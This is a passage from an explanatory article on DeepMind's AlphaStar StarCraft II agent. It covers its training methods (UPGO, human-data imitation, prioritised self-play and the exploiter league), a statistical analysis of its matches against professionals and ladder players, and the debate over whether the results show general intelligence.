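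The upgoing policy update (UPGO) was new with AlphaStar. It lets the agent learn from a good stretch of play in a game that it later lost. UPGO calculates the return from an action as

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1) if the next action did at least as well as expected,
G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) otherwise.

The training algorithm then changes the probability of the action in proportion to ρ × (G(t) − V(t)). To calculate G(t), it follows the recorded game for as long as the agent keeps doing well, then switches to the estimated value at the first poor action.

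Suppose a Terran agent in an even position (V = 0) flies Marines behind the enemy mineral line. The value rises to 0.3 when they land and to 0.5 after they kill the workers. The agent then marches its main army into a trap, the value falls to −0.4, and it loses. Based on the final result, the decision to fly the Marines in scores −1 − 0 = −1, so training would discourage a good move. UPGO instead uses the value just before the blunder, which gives the decision a score of 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. The method is optimistic because it rewards a good stretch even if it came from luck or an opponent's mistake.

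In the test against ten fixed opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of their games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

### Why the agent kept following human examples

These methods are much better at improving what an agent already does than at finding something entirely new. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that is good with ground units. To use aircraft well, it would have to build a Starport, spend resources on aircraft and control them skilfully, over thousands of steps. An agent that tries aircraft without that skill loses more often, so it learns through reinforcement learning to stop trying them. According to DeepMind, an agent without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies, even in a good league.

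AlphaStar therefore used human games throughout reinforcement learning. Every agent started from the imitation network, and training penalised it more the further its action probabilities moved from that network's. An agent could still depart from human play if doing so won enough games to outweigh the penalty, but the penalty made it less likely to drop a strategy just because its first attempts had failed.

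The main agents also received additional rewards for following a z drawn at random from human games. One reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. An agent that leaves out one of the 20 items has a distance of 1. Another reward depended on how many entries differed between the records of what the human and the agent had made. Each reward applied only a quarter of the time. In some games the agent had no z to follow and chose its own strategy.

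The team measured the effect in shortened training runs on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss. The ratings use DeepMind's internal Elo scale, on which a bot that never acts is rated 0.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in Elite | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
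| + penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| + z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up below the easiest built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Adding a penalty for straying from human play during this learning gained another 380. Most of the progress after imitation therefore also depended on human games.

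However, each run lasted only 10^10 steps, or a little over two days at the learner's usual 50,000 steps a second, while the full agents trained for 44 days. Learning from scratch failed within that limit, but a much longer run might have done better. The ratings are also only a rough guide to win rates. A lead of 333 points should give the imitation agent a win rate of about 70% against Elite, but DeepMind's imitation agents won at least 87% of games against it.

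Liu and colleagues object that so much human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. The penalty is designed to favor imitation. In the full training run, the exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents changed theirs more slowly. But the ratings suggest that AlphaStar would have been weaker with less human data, at least with the training time it had.

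Liu and colleagues also wrote a smaller version of the whole system from the published description. Its LSTM had one layer instead of three, and it trained four agents at a time instead of twelve. The code ran as expected, but they called the final performance "not ideal". They hadn't finished the part that generates z, so their result is weak evidence of whether the full method would work for other teams.

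### How self-play goes in circles

An agent trained by plain self-play can cycle through rushing, early defence and fast expansion. If version 1 rushes, version 2 defends, version 3 expands and version 4 rushes again, each version beats the one before it. The agent appears to improve steadily, but version 4 plays like version 1 and loses to version 2.

Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions. Returning to rushing no longer works, because version 2, which beats it, is still among the opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this leads in theory to a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

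Equal mixing wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time, and it gives too little weight to rare weaknesses. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time and always loses to the hundredth. Only one game in a hundred is against the opponent that exploits its weakness, so the agent could ignore that opponent and still win 89% of its games on average.

AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses harder opponents more often. If x is the agent's estimated chance of beating a past player, that player gets a weight of

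(1 − x)^p,

and the share of games against it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Vinyals and colleagues leave p open in their description, while Liu and colleagues and DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source implementation of the league, use p = 2 for the main agents.

If p = 2 and the agent beats three past players with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives the share of games the agent plays against each player, about 1%, 28% and 71%. In the example with 100 past players, the one that always wins gets a weight of 1 and the other 99 get 0.01 each, so the agent plays about half its games against the one that always wins.

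An agent that faces only very strong opponents may lose every game, and then it learns almost nothing about which of its actions were better. For such agents, AlphaStar instead uses the weight x(1 − x), which is largest for opponents of equal strength.

| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal shares | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
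| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The team compared these methods in the same shortened setting, using only main agents. They recorded each agent's Elo and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Method | Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

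Combining self-play with games against past versions produced an agent only 21 Elo points stronger than self-play alone, a negligible lead. But the ratings did not measure how much each agent had forgotten. The self-play agent lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself, while the combined agent won at least 71% against each of its own earlier versions. Agents trained by the two methods that used only past opponents forgot little but learned much more slowly.

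### The league

Better matchmaking helps only if some opponents can exploit the agent's weaknesses, and the agent's own past versions may never discover them. DeepMind compares its solution to practising with friends. A useful training partner doesn't have to beat everybody and can spend the whole session attacking one flaw in the other player's game.

The league trained twelve agents at once: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Main agents trained to beat every player in the league. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end of training, the league had almost 900 players.

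| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 50% past players chosen by PFSP, 35% self-play, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or older copies of them if the current ones are too strong | Past players chosen by PFSP |
| Add a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
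| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | 25% of the time after a copy |

Suppose the Protoss main agent rarely builds anything that can detect invisible units. A main exploiter, which starts from the imitation network and plays the current main agents, might then specialise in Dark Templar, Protoss fighters that are invisible without a detector. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network. The main agent keeps losing to the copy, so PFSP matches the two often. As the main agent learns to build detectors, it wins more of these games and PFSP schedules fewer of them. The copy stays in the league, so if the main agent later stops building detectors, it will start losing to the copy again and PFSP will match them more often.

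Each time the exploiters are reset to the imitation network, they start again from human play and can quickly find a different weakness. It doesn't matter if the new strategy would fail against everyone else. Without the reset, an exploiter would probably refine its old attack or turn into another all-round player.

A new exploiter often loses nearly every game against a main agent that has trained for weeks. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting, and faces stronger copies as it improves. Liu and colleagues use a 10% threshold in their version.

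The preliminary AlphaStar used a looser system, in which DeepMind gave each agent its own goal, such as beating one particular competitor or winning while building more of a certain unit, and adjusted these goals during training. New agents branched off from existing ones. For the matches against professionals, the team chose several agents from the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit, so a human opponent faced a different agent from game to game. The later version has only one network per race to cover all its strategies, so it matters more that each network is consistently strong against many styles.

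The team again used the shortened Protoss setting to test the exploiters. They compared the main agents' Elo, and they also compared whole leagues by relative population performance. This measure takes the mixture of agents from each league that is hardest to exploit and calculates the expected result when the two mixtures play each other.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
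|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The full league's main agents rate 284 Elo points above those that trained without exploiters, which corresponds to winning about 67% of games between them. The population score rises far more steeply, from 6% to 62%. Some of that increase is expected because exploiters add to the specialists available for the league's mixture. The Elo difference is better evidence that the main agents themselves improved, though some of that gain may come from additional computing, because every exploiter is another network that trains and produces games.

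The full 44-day run is consistent with the main agents becoming harder to exploit. Main exploiters grew less successful as training went on, even though they always started from the same imitation network and had the same time limit. Recent players also held most of the weight in the league's Nash equilibrium. Old players would have kept returning to it if training had gone in circles, so new strategies were mostly replacing old ones for good. One player created on day 20, for example, entered the equilibrium immediately and stayed until newer agents completely dominated it five days later.

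Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 opponents kept out of the league. Each followed a strategy that the team had picked by hand, such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the enemy base. The main agents never practised against these opponents but did better against them as training progressed. However, the test opponents used z to follow their strategies and had trained by AlphaStar's own methods, without exploiters. A person who sets out to beat AlphaStar, by contrast, may try something that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the exploiters' games.

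## The matches against human players

At Blizzard's fan convention, BlizzCon, on 3 November 2018, someone asked Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the AlphaStar team, whether people could play the agent that day, and he said it was still a bit early in the research. Less than six weeks later, AlphaStar won five games in a row against a professional, according to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). Over the following year it played a second professional, anonymous players on the public ladder and, at the next BlizzCon, visitors and a former world champion.

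| Date | Human side | Races and maps | AlphaStar side | Games AlphaStar won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Five preliminary agents, one game each | 5 of 5 |
| 19 December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Five preliminary agents, one game each | 5 of 5 |
| 24 January 2019 | Komincz, live | Protoss against Protoss | One new agent with a camera | 0 of 1 |
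| Summer 2019 | Ladder players in Europe | All races, four maps | Final version, one network per race | 61 of 90 |
| November 2019 | Joona "Serral" Sotala | Accounts differ | Not known | 4 of 5, according to forum posts |

### Ten wins and a loss

Both December series took place on the map Catalyst LE, in version 4.6.2. DeepMind had limited the agents to Protoss to save training time and reduce noise in the results of its internal league, so the ten games cover only one of the six race pairings. These preliminary agents also did not have to move a camera and had looser limits on their actions than the later version.

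Wünsch plays Zerg professionally but faced the agents as Protoss, his second-best race, which he still played at a strong level that DeepMind described as Grandmaster. Komincz was a harder test because he specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. The agents had trained for another week before playing him. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019.

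The esports site TL.net noted in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* that one agent built large numbers of Disruptors, which fire slow but very destructive shots, while others relied on Stalkers, which can teleport short distances. In the discussion of the article, one poster wrote that Wünsch didn't know he was facing a new agent in each game. After each defeat he tried to counter what he had just seen, but the next agent played differently.

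During the January broadcast, Komincz played one more game, against a new agent that had to move a camera to see the map in detail. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the league that produced his December opponents. Komincz won after finding a way to exploit its poor handling of units. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) summarized the results in its headline as "Pro-Gamers Went One for 11".

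One defeat is weak evidence of how often that agent would have lost, since an agent that could beat Komincz in 95% of games would still lose one in twenty. Because the agent had changed, it is also impossible to tell from the score whether Komincz had improved since December or was facing a weaker opponent.

### What a 5–0 result can support

If a single agent had played all five games against Komincz, with the same chance p of winning each and no game affecting the next, its chance of winning 5–0 would have been p^5. For an agent equal to Komincz in skill, that is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the result would be fairly good evidence that the agent was the better player under those conditions.

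It is much weaker evidence about how much better. A common way to set a lower limit is to find the win rate at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

p^5 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

A 5–0 result gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 55% on an agent's win rate, so it is compatible with an agent that wins only slightly more than half its games. Under Blizzard's rating model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a small lead of about 70 points. To show with the same confidence that it wins at least 90% of games against an opponent, an agent would have to win 29 in a row.

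But five agents played one game each. For any one of them, the same calculation gives 0.05^(1/1), or 5%, which is almost uninformative. Another poster in the TL.net discussion called the distinction between one agent and several a misconception, because one can always treat several agents as a single composite player.

The objection is partly right. If the five agents have different chances of winning, the probability of a 5–0 result is the product of those chances. For a given average, that product is largest when the chances are all equal, so an average win rate below 55% would produce a 5–0 result less than 5% of the time, however the individual rates varied. The 55% bound therefore holds for the average of the five agents.

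However, one of the agents could be very weak even if their average win rate is high. Suppose four of the agents always beat Komincz and the fifth beats him only 5% of the time. Their average is 81%, and they would still sweep the series one time in twenty. If Komincz could play the fifth agent repeatedly, he would win nearly every game. Professionals normally play a series against one opponent and learn from each game, but they could do little of this in the December matches because they faced a new agent every game.

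Pooling the two series gives ten wins in a row and a 95% lower confidence bound on the win rate of 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. This figure averages over ten agents with different amounts of training and two opponents, one of whom was not playing his usual race. The ten games show that AlphaStar could beat professionals in this one setting, which no StarCraft agent had done before, but its win rate against a prepared professional remains almost entirely unknown.

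### Ninety games on the European ladder

The ladder test was meant to measure AlphaStar's strength against ordinary opponents under ordinary matchmaking. On 10 July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that an experimental version would play on the European server. Players could opt in, and most did. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so its opponents usually didn't know when they were facing it, though Korzekwa describes players trying to identify it and posting recordings of suspicious games.

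Blizzard's matchmaking chose the opponents and the maps. But Blizzard had changed the set of ranked maps a few weeks earlier, and instead of retraining the agents, the team had them play only on the four maps that remained from the old set of seven. Vinyals and colleagues point out that human players also choose which maps to play and must accept at least four.

The team tested agents from three stages of training. The imitation agents played 30 games per race before any league training. The midpoint agents, after 27 days in the league, played 60 games per race and placed within the top 0.5% of players. The team stopped that test because people had begun to identify the accounts after 50 games. The ratings were still rising, so the midpoint agents may have been somewhat better than their ratings. The final agents, after 44 days, played 30 games per race from several accounts at once, partly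 to avoid recognition.

| AlphaStar's race | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | All games | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

Vinyals and colleagues calculated these ratings themselves. The final accounts started with ratings drawn from the midpoint results, and the usual step-by-step updates would have needed many games to correct a bad start. The team instead chose the rating that made each agent's 30 results most likely, given its opponents' ratings and Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning. They checked the method on Wünsch's latest 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 on Battle.net.

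The same formula gives a rough estimate of how strong AlphaStar's opponents were. The Protoss agent won 83% of its games, which corresponds to a lead of about 550 points, so its opponents would have been rated around 5,700 if they had all been equally strong. The Terran and Zerg agents won 60%, a lead of about 140 points, which puts their typical opponents at about 5,900 and 5,700. These were very good players, but most were probably several hundred points below Wünsch.

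Thirty games also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval is roughly 300 points either way for the Protoss agent and 260 for the other two. The 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran could easily be due to chance, while the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg probably reflects a real difference. There are too few games against each race to conclude much from those results. The AlphaStar Zerg agent's rating of 6,500 against Zerg players, for example, is based on only six games.

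The main result holds despite this uncertainty, because even a pessimistic estimate puts AlphaStar's weakest race, Zerg, in about the top 0.5% of ranked players. Near the bottom of its interval, the Zerg agent would have a rating of about 5,575, and in the same data a rating of 5,531 is higher than that of 99.5% of ranked players.

### What "above 99.8%" counts

The best-known result of the ladder test is that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. The final agents won 61 of their 90 games, or 68%. Wells, in *DeepMind, A.I. firm behind AlphaGo, has just conquered another classic game*, misread the ranking to mean that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of the opponents it faced.

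The 99.8% figure is the rough share of ranked players on the European server who had a lower rating than AlphaStar. It covers about 90,000 people who had played enough ranked games in the preceding months to receive a league, almost none of whom ever played AlphaStar. Since ladder opponents are of similar strength, even an extremely good player loses a fair share of games. But against someone rated 3,500, already better than 78% of players, each of the three agents would have a more than 99.99% chance of winning according to the rating formula.

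The list includes everybody from beginners to professionals, so the percentage is less impressive than it first appears. Most of the 90,000 players play for fun. About 60 players (0.07%) were rated above the Protoss agent, about 130 above the Terran agent and about 220 above the Zerg agent. The list also leaves out anyone who played only on other servers, including those in Korea and North America.

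### From Grandmaster to the best professionals

The Grandmaster league covers such a wide range of skill that a world champion would win nearly every game against a Grandmaster at the lower end. The table uses the rating formula to show how far AlphaStar was from different points in that range. It gives each agent's estimated chance of winning one game against Wünsch at his 2019 rating, a player rated 6,500 (about 35 people on the European server were rated higher) and a hypothetical player rated 7,000.

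| AlphaStar's race | Against 6,336 (Wünsch) | Against 6,500 | Against 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 46% | 35% | 10% |
| Terran | 31% | 21% | 5% |
| Zerg | 19% | 12% | 2% |

These are extrapolations, but Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's results on the ladder followed the formula closely, as did those of human players above 6,000. By this measure, the Protoss agent was about as strong as Wünsch, a professional who was not among the very best, and the other two agents were clearly weaker. A longer match would favor the stronger player more. An agent with a 35% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-five series about 23% of the time, and one with a 10% chance wins about one series in a hundred.

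The formula also assumes that nobody studies the opponent. Players on the ladder met AlphaStar without warning, usually only once, so they could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly. Komincz said, in a comment that DeepMind published with the results, that as a professional he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans". That describes its rank fairly but overstates its record, because it also lost 29 games to players who were mostly not among the very best.

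A few days after the paper appeared, visitors to BlizzCon on 1 and 2 November 2019 could play against AlphaStar on computers in the convention's arcade, according to *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. Joona "Serral" Sotala, the Finnish Zerg player who had won the world championship the year before, also played it there.

The evidence about Sotala's games is poor. In a TL.net thread that includes posts by franzji (2019), one user reported that AlphaStar had won 4–1 with both sides playing Zerg, and linked to messages by Wünsch, who had worked with DeepMind on the project. Another user thought that Protoss had been played. A later poster in *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance*, a thread on Blizzard's own forum, gave the score as 3–0 with AlphaStar playing Protoss. Both scores could be right if those three games were among the five, but then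 the first user was wrong about the races.

The TL.net thread also contains a claim that Sotala could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keyboard shortcuts professionals use to give most of their orders. Top players practise with the same key layout for years, so this would have been a serious handicap.

Taken at face value, a 4–1 score is compatible with an AlphaStar win rate as low as about 34%. A rate that low would fit the Protoss agent's ladder rating if Sotala was playing like somebody rated 6,500, whether because of the unfamiliar equipment or because he had never met the agent before. If he was playing at 7,000, an agent with the Protoss agent's ladder rating would win at least four games out of five less than once in a thousand attempts, so AlphaStar would have had to be considerably better than its ladder results suggest. Five informal games with disputed races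 and a borrowed keyboard are too little evidence to tell which was the case.

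## What different observers conclude from these results

Observers generally accept that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, but they disagree about what follows from it. DeepMind's researchers took the result as evidence that general learning methods will also work on other complex problems. Critics answered that AlphaStar had learned a single game, at great expense, and that this is little evidence of general intelligence. Some academics who study games think both sides infer too much from one score.

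### Evidence that learning methods scale

Vinyals and colleagues, who built AlphaStar, write that over a decade of competitions, the strongest bots simplified important parts of the game, used superhuman abilities or relied on hand-built components. Even with these advantages, none came close to the top human players. AlphaStar did much better with neural networks, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, which researchers also use on problems unrelated to StarCraft.

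The team argues that StarCraft resembles tasks outside games, such as robotics, driving and personal assistance. A self-driving car, for example, has to act in real time, can combine its controls in many ways and can't see a cyclist behind a parked van. It may also face situations that nobody planned for. The paper cautiously concludes that general-purpose learning "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". DeepMind's public announcement more boldly called the results "strong evidence" that such techniques can scale to complex environments with multiple actors. The paper's wording is easier to defend, because one success shows that the methods can cope with these difficulties but not how often they will.

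DeepMind also presented AlphaStar as the latest in a series. IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon in 1992 by playing against itself. AlphaGo and AlphaZero did the same in Go and chess, and OpenAI Five in the team game Dota 2. The games became harder for computers while the basic method changed fairly little, and a pattern lasting almost thirty years is better evidence than one result. But the series contains only games, and a list of successes leaves out whatever failed. Some signs of wider use had appeared by early 2020, when Risi and Preuss reported in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, a review of the field, that advances in game AI were starting to reach robotics and chemical synthesis.

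David Silver, one of the leaders of the AlphaStar project, later made a broader version of the argument with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained mainly on human data is approaching a limit, because the best data is running out and imitation alone is unlikely to take a system far beyond people. They expect the next large gains to come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

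AlphaStar's training followed a similar path, from human games to league play. On the ladder, its final agents averaged about 2,350 points more than the agents that had only imitated people. By Blizzard's formula, a player that far ahead wins practically every game. This is the best support from StarCraft for Silver and Sutton's view. However, in DeepMind's shortened tests, agents trained by reinforcement learning without human games ended up below the weakest built-in opponent. There is good evidence that experience can take an agent far beyond the people it copied, but much weaker evidence that experience is enough without human games.

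The inference from StarCraft to the world outside games is the easiest to dispute, and Silver and Sutton themselves provide the main objection. They list StarCraft II among the problems that reinforcement learning mastered in simulation, and concede that such agents did not move from simulation to reality. AlphaStar could lose any number of games and waste only computing time, and every game had a clear result. A self-driving car can't practise by crashing on real roads, and nobody has an exact definition of winning for a personal assistant. The AlphaStar team's comparison lists features that StarCraft shares with these tasks but omits these two differences, which matter a great deal to a method that learns from millions of wins and losses.

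Silver and Sutton think researchers can train agents on tasks that lack a game's clear definition of winning by basing rewards on measurable outcomes. An agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded for changes in heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each one counts. This may work, but AlphaStar's success is little evidence for it, because the StarCraft team never had to work out what the agent should be trying to achieve.

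### Skill at one game

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised claims that success in games shows general ability. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that DeepMind had overstated how much its Go programs learned without human help. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he distinguished narrow from robust intelligence. A narrow system does one thing extremely well but needs extensive retraining if the board changes size or a video game gets new characters but keeps the same logic. A robust system can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult.

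By these definitions AlphaStar looks narrow. It used a separate network for each race, and when Blizzard changed the ladder maps, the team kept using the old ones instead of retraining. Nobody showed whether the existing agents could play well on the new maps.

Marcus quotes a similar complaint from the AI researcher François Chollet, who called existing systems "brittle, data-hungry" and unable to take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score matters less if it took an enormous amount of practice. Nearly a million human games and six weeks of training on specialised chips would count heavily against AlphaStar.

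Marcus uses a small experiment to explain why a trained network may not have learned the task it scores well on. The network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but all its training examples are even, so they end in 0. It correctly copies 1110, which it was not trained on, but it also answers 1110 when given 1111. A person would have understood the rule as "copy the number", while the network learned that the last digit is always 0. Both rules give the same answers for even numbers, so a test with only even numbers can't show which one the network learned. Similarly, an agent could win millions of StarCraft games because it has learned general principles or just what works against the opponents it trained with, and its win rate against those opponents might be the same either way.

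Marcus directly disagrees with Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus replies that Sutton's examples are closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition. He contrasts them with the Apollo 13 mission, when engineers had to solve an air filter problem before the astronauts ran out of air. The engineers had never seen the problem before and couldn't practise solving it a million times.

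The most detailed criticism of AlphaStar itself came from orthonormal (2019), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The writer thought that making reinforcement learning work with so many possible situations was a real achievement. But the writer, who used to watch a lot of professional StarCraft II, thought AlphaStar used little strategy, because it had a few solid plans for each race and excellent unit control but adjusted poorly to what the opponent was doing.

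According to orthonormal, AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning of the form "if I do X, they could do Y, so I should do something else". The league could produce similar behaviour only by trial and error. An agent learns to do Y, agents that do X start losing, and training gradually replaces X. An agent would therefore have no good response to a strategy that never appeared in the league. In one game, AlphaStar built its factories so close together that its new units couldn't get out. It destroyed one factory instead of lifting it out of the way, then began rebuilding it in the same place before the units had left. Readers traced this game to the midpoint agent, not the final one.

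The post also argued that AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents were weaker against human Zerg players than against the other races, because the league's Zerg agents relied on early attacks and so gave them no practice against a strong Zerg late in the game. The 90 final ladder games show no sign of this weakness, though the relevant games are few and the opponents varied in strength. The Protoss and Terran agents won 20 of 27 games against Zerg (74%) and 23 of 33 against the other two races (70%).

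AlphaStar's games against Sotala at BlizzCon led orthonormal to make a larger correction. The post had suggested that DeepMind was giving up before its agent could beat the very best players, and orthonormal withdrew this claim in the comments. According to the same comment, AlphaStar won three games as Protoss and one as Zerg and lost one as Terran, which would reconcile the 4–1 and 3–0 scores that other posters gave. Orthonormal still saw the old problems in the Terran game, where AlphaStar kept building units suited to an early Zerg attack while Sotala's late-game army destroyed them.

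Other players saw some originality in AlphaStar's play. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional, said in DeepMind's announcement that it made him question how much of the game professionals had explored. AlphaStar built more workers than it needed so that a raid would do less harm, which people discussed a lot in early 2019. But by the end of 2020, a LessWrong commenter who followed the GSL, a leading Korean league, knew of no professional who had adopted the habit for that reason in 1,003 games. TD-Gammon, by contrast, changed how people open in backgammon. The apparent lack of adoption is weak evidence against AlphaStar's originality, since a habit that suits a machine may not suit people.

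The most doubtful step in orthonormal's argument is the inference from AlphaStar's mistakes to the claim that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce causal reasoning. One commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go at a professional level without searching ahead, even in positions that weren't in its training, and asked how this differed from the reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacked. If causal reasoning is a kind of computation, a large enough network might learn it. Others replied that AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaStar, had learned from the results of a search during training. The exchange didn't settle whether these methods can produce causal reasoning, but it showed that AlphaStar's bad building placement is much better evidence about that one agent than about a whole class of methods.

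Marcus's wider argument has a similar problem. In 2020 he wrote that training nearly blank systems on massive data sets had failed to produce reliable reasoning. His examples came from GPT-2, an early language model that failed to keep track of where someone had left their laundry. Five years later, Silver and Sutton described a single language model that could write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose illnesses. Marcus's examples are out of date, though he would still question how reliable such systems are. The breadth he found lacking in game-playing systems came from training on massive amounts of human data. This supports the narrower claim about AlphaStar. Silver and Sutton say researchers largely set aside game-style reinforcement learning for a time because language models could do so many more things.

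### Games as measuring instruments

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and three colleagues asked whether any match between a person and a machine could show that the machine has human-level intelligence. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, conclude that it couldn't. They list seven ways in which a match may be unfair:

- what each side can see
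- what it can do, and how quickly
- how much it has practised
- what knowledge it received from others
- how much computing power it has
- whether it gets tired or nervous
- what it knows about the world outside the game

Some differences between AI agents and human players favour the machine, and others favour the person. Human players know before their first game that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting. DeepMind could restrict AlphaStar to a camera view and limit its actions, but it couldn't give the agent a person's everyday experience, nor could a professional match the agent's 44 days of nonstop training. Canaan and colleagues argue that the contest would be completely fair only if the opponent were essentially a flesh-and-blood human.

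They also repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning against treating performance as competence. We can safely assume that the world's best human Go player could play on a smaller board or at least learn to play passable chess. A program that plays Go just as well may be unable to do either. A high score can also hide weaknesses in how a program plays the game it was trained on. When OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 agent for four days in 2019, the agent won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

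Canaan and colleagues see some value in game results. After a program reaches a milestone, researchers often try to reach it again with less human knowledge, less training or slower reactions. For example, DeepMind's changes to AlphaStar between January and October 2019 included a camera view and stricter action limits. Canaan and colleagues also point out that an advantage that makes a match unfair, such as the ability to handle more information than a person could, may be desirable in a practical system.

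If a single game can't show general ability, a natural response is to use many games and measures. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* argues that games together test a wide range of abilities, from spatial reasoning and long-term planning to social intuition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, lists two milestones for game playing. One is to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time using only video of the screen. The other is to play any new computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of practice. AlphaStar reached neither, since it received a list of units instead of video and trained on only one game. An agent could also reach the first milestone without getting any closer to the second.

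The weak point is the assumption that a collection of games measures generality better than one game does. A collection covers more abilities, but developers can train for it too, and an agent that has learned fifty games may still fail at the fifty-first. Testing agents on unfamiliar games helps with this problem. Someone still has to show that game scores predict how well a system does at other things, and Canaan and colleagues' arguments about fairness don't show that.

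### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement depends on six factual questions. The answers may support different conclusions about AlphaStar, and if they do, a single verdict would be misleading.

| Question | Would suggest that the methods scale | Would suggest a narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AlphaStar still wins when its control is no faster or more precise than a person's | Its wins depend on control that no person could match |
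| Robustness | Agents cope with strategies they never trained against | Players who find a weakness can keep winning with it |
| Cost and transfer | New agents need far less training, or carry their skill to new maps and games | Each new map or game needs a similar amount of training |
| What a score measures | Better scores in small battles go with better play in full games | Agents improve by learning the quirks of the test |
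| General-purpose models | Language models play well without special training for StarCraft | They play well only with a lot of hand-written help |
| Safety | Training against exploiters also makes agents behave more safely outside the game | It only makes them harder to beat |

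## Whether AlphaStar won by better decisions or by faster control

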